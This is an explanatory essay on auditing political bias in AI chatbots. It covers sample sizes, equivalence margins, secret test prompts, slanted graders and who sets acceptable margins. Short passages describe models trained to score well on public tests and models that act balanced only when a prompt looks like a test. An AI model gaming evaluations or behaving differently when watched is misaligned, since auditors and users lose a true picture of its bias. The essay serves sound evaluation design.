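A crude correction can make other biases worse, so the developer should list several untargeted biases in advance and measure each before and after the correction. Only increases matter here, so each bias needs just one test, which it passes if the upper end of the interval for the change is below the margin. With an assumed standard deviation of 1 point and an assumed margin of 0.1, each test needs about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing if the bias has not changed.

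If the list of biases is long, a developer who has made none of them worse would still probably fail. If 20 biases are all unchanged and each independently has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer would need about 1,550 prompts for each bias, or 31,000 in total. Automatic graders can easily handle that many, but human graders would be expensive.

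The list of biases will never be complete. An auditor should be able to add a few that the developer did not know about in advance. Otherwise, the developer could address only the biases on the list.

### Comparing a developer's rules with its model's answers

To test a published rule, someone must find requests for which it clearly implies a certain kind of answer. Anthropic, for example, wants nobody to be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Testers could show people answers without the model's name and ask them to guess whether the model is conservative or liberal. If the answers contain no clue and the guessers don't already favor one label, about half of the guesses should be "liberal". Showing that the share is within 5 percentage points of 50% would take about 860 independent guesses.

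Outsiders can't make this comparison if the rules are secret. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images that showed soldiers and politicians of varied race and gender in historical settings where almost all of them had been men of European descent. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders complained about the lack of information on how Gemini generated the images.

A developer does not pass just because its chatbot follows the rules set for it. An openly partisan chatbot might follow its rules perfectly and still fail the test for average slant.

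### Testing with prompts the developer has not seen

If a test's prompts are public, anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also train their models on those prompts. A model may then do well on them without becoming less biased elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found this risk when they trained Claude on scenarios similar to those in a test of misconduct.

Independent testers can keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that automatically writes realistic, open-ended questions designed to reveal bias, and presents a fixed set of questions that people have checked. The paper also notes that existing tests can mark an answer as prejudiced even though it rejects a prejudiced premise, so new questions need better scoring too.

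Comparing scores on public and secret prompts can reveal whether a model was trained to do well on the public ones. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind and pass rates near 95%, a gap of more than about 2 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The secret prompts might be harder, so the tester should also run both sets on a model trained before the public set existed. If the older model shows no gap and the newer one does, the newer model has probably learned the public prompts.

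Outside testers may also have political motives, so they should follow strict rules themselves. For example, *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in international conflicts, set the plan for its human study before collecting the data, recorded the exact version of each model, and had people judge answers blind. It also stored every answer with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. All this was possible because the models it tested have public weights. For a commercial chatbot, the company would have to keep the tested version available.

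Replications also have to be large enough to test the score they are checking. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, examines a 99% even-handedness score that Anthropic reported for Claude in October. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two Claude models, and between 34 and 36 passed. Even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of 92%, so a test of this size can neither confirm nor refute a score of 99%.

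Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes one of the larger independent projects under way. The British fact-checking charity asks leading models the same questions every day and promises to publish the results in full. It measures, among other things, balance on democratically important questions. Daily repetition should reveal when an update changes a model's answers. But developers can more easily prepare for fixed questions, so a shared standard would also need some that change.

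Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government, which has political interests of its own. Forum AI builds evaluations itself, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, but it also applies to evaluation companies, which should publish who pays them and let others check their graders.

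### What happens after a failed test

When a pricing system fails under Huang and Hooker's protocol, the auditor looks for the variables that drive the gap and checks whether the gap is concentrated in particular regions or levels of risk. The company can then remove or adjust a variable, retrain the system or monitor it. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to find the topics and kinds of request that cause the failure, correct the model by a fixed date and test it on new prompts. If it fails again, the buyer or regulator could restrict the use in question. For example, an employer might have to stop using a model to screen applicants but could still use it to draft job advertisements.

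A biased model can pass by luck if its developer repeats the test often enough, so every result should count, including those from before the correction.

Because developers have a duty to correct failures, a company that publishes an excellent record of a failed attempt still fails. A regulator might reasonably give it more time, since the record shows what the company has already tried. But the company must still reduce the bias, not just disclose it. Huang and Hooker cite a 2024 study by Rhue, in which people judging emotions relied on biased scores from software even after being told about its limitations. A developer whose model never had much bias should pass without any record of effort to reduce it.

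### Who decides how much bias is acceptable?

Statistical methods can show whether a difference is within a margin, but not which margin is right. Regulators in some fields have proposed numbers. A draft insurance regulation in Colorado uses a price gap of 5%, and employment guidelines use a ratio of 0.8 between selection rates.

Political slant has no such number. *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about AI chatbots. If a government agency set the margin and chose the topics, the ruling party could adjust both to suit itself.

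An alternative is to let people on each side judge. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes the goal of *maximum equal approval*, under which as many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Both conditions are necessary, because approval could be equal but as low as 10% on each side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 participants, who gave 208,152 evaluations of AI answers.

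This measure is attractive for disputes about values because it does not depend on one company's idea of balance. Someone still has to decide which sides to ask and how unequal their approval may be. It is less suitable for factual questions, such as the causes of climate change, on which public opinion is a poor guide.

Parliamentary votes are another outside reference. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with those of real parties. This comparison can show which parties a model resembles, but not how close to any of them it should be.

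If the developer publishes the full confidence interval, readers who disagree about the margin can each apply their own to the same result. An interval of 0.02 to 0.08, for example, passes with a margin of 0.1 but not with a margin of 0.05. For an official verdict, the margin should be fixed in advance, since a developer could otherwise choose one just wide enough to pass. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for choosing the margin after seeing the data, but the usual error rates do not apply to an ordinary test used that way.

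### Graders with a slant of their own

A biased grader can make a fair model fail or a slanted one pass, because

measured slant = model's slant + grader's slant.

Suppose a grader rates Democratic essays 0.2 points too generously compared with Republican ones. A balanced model would then appear to favour Democrats by 0.2 points, and a model that favoured Republicans by 0.2 points would appear balanced. If the grader's error stays constant, it cancels out when scores from before and after a correction are compared. Slanted graders are therefore a more serious problem for claims that little bias remains than for claims about how much it changed.

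Testers can look for the error by giving the grader pairs of essays that people from both parties have judged equally good. They can also use several graders with different tendencies, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) did to compare the neutrality of two online encyclopedias. But extra graders help little if most models share a slant. Suppose the errors of different graders have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging three graders would then reduce the variance of the error by only 27%, and adding more graders would reduce it by at most 40%.

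Technical differences between graders can matter too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that Claude graded answers using the probabilities it assigned to possible ratings, while GPT-5 graded them in its written output, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both. A standard should name the grader and its scoring method, and require people to check a random sample of its judgments.

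### Models that recognise a test

A model could also give balanced answers when a prompt looks like a test and less balanced ones in ordinary use. Keeping prompts secret does not prevent this if they still look like a test. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic requests. Realism matters even when the model does not detect the test, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding an employer's details to a simple hiring test brought back a bias that had seemed to be gone.

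Tests in people's own accounts, like CITP's, are more realistic, but their baseline answers are harder to keep free of personalisation. Even with memory turned off, chatbots often have access to a user's full name and approximate location, so CITP's baseline answers may have been partly personalised.

A direct check would be to send the same political request in two forms, one in the style of a known test and one as a user might write it. Each form would need several paraphrases to separate the effect of style from that of exact wording. If the difference in slant is within the margin, the result of the formal test probably applies to ordinary use too. If the difference is larger, the verdict should be based on the realistic requests, whatever the reason.
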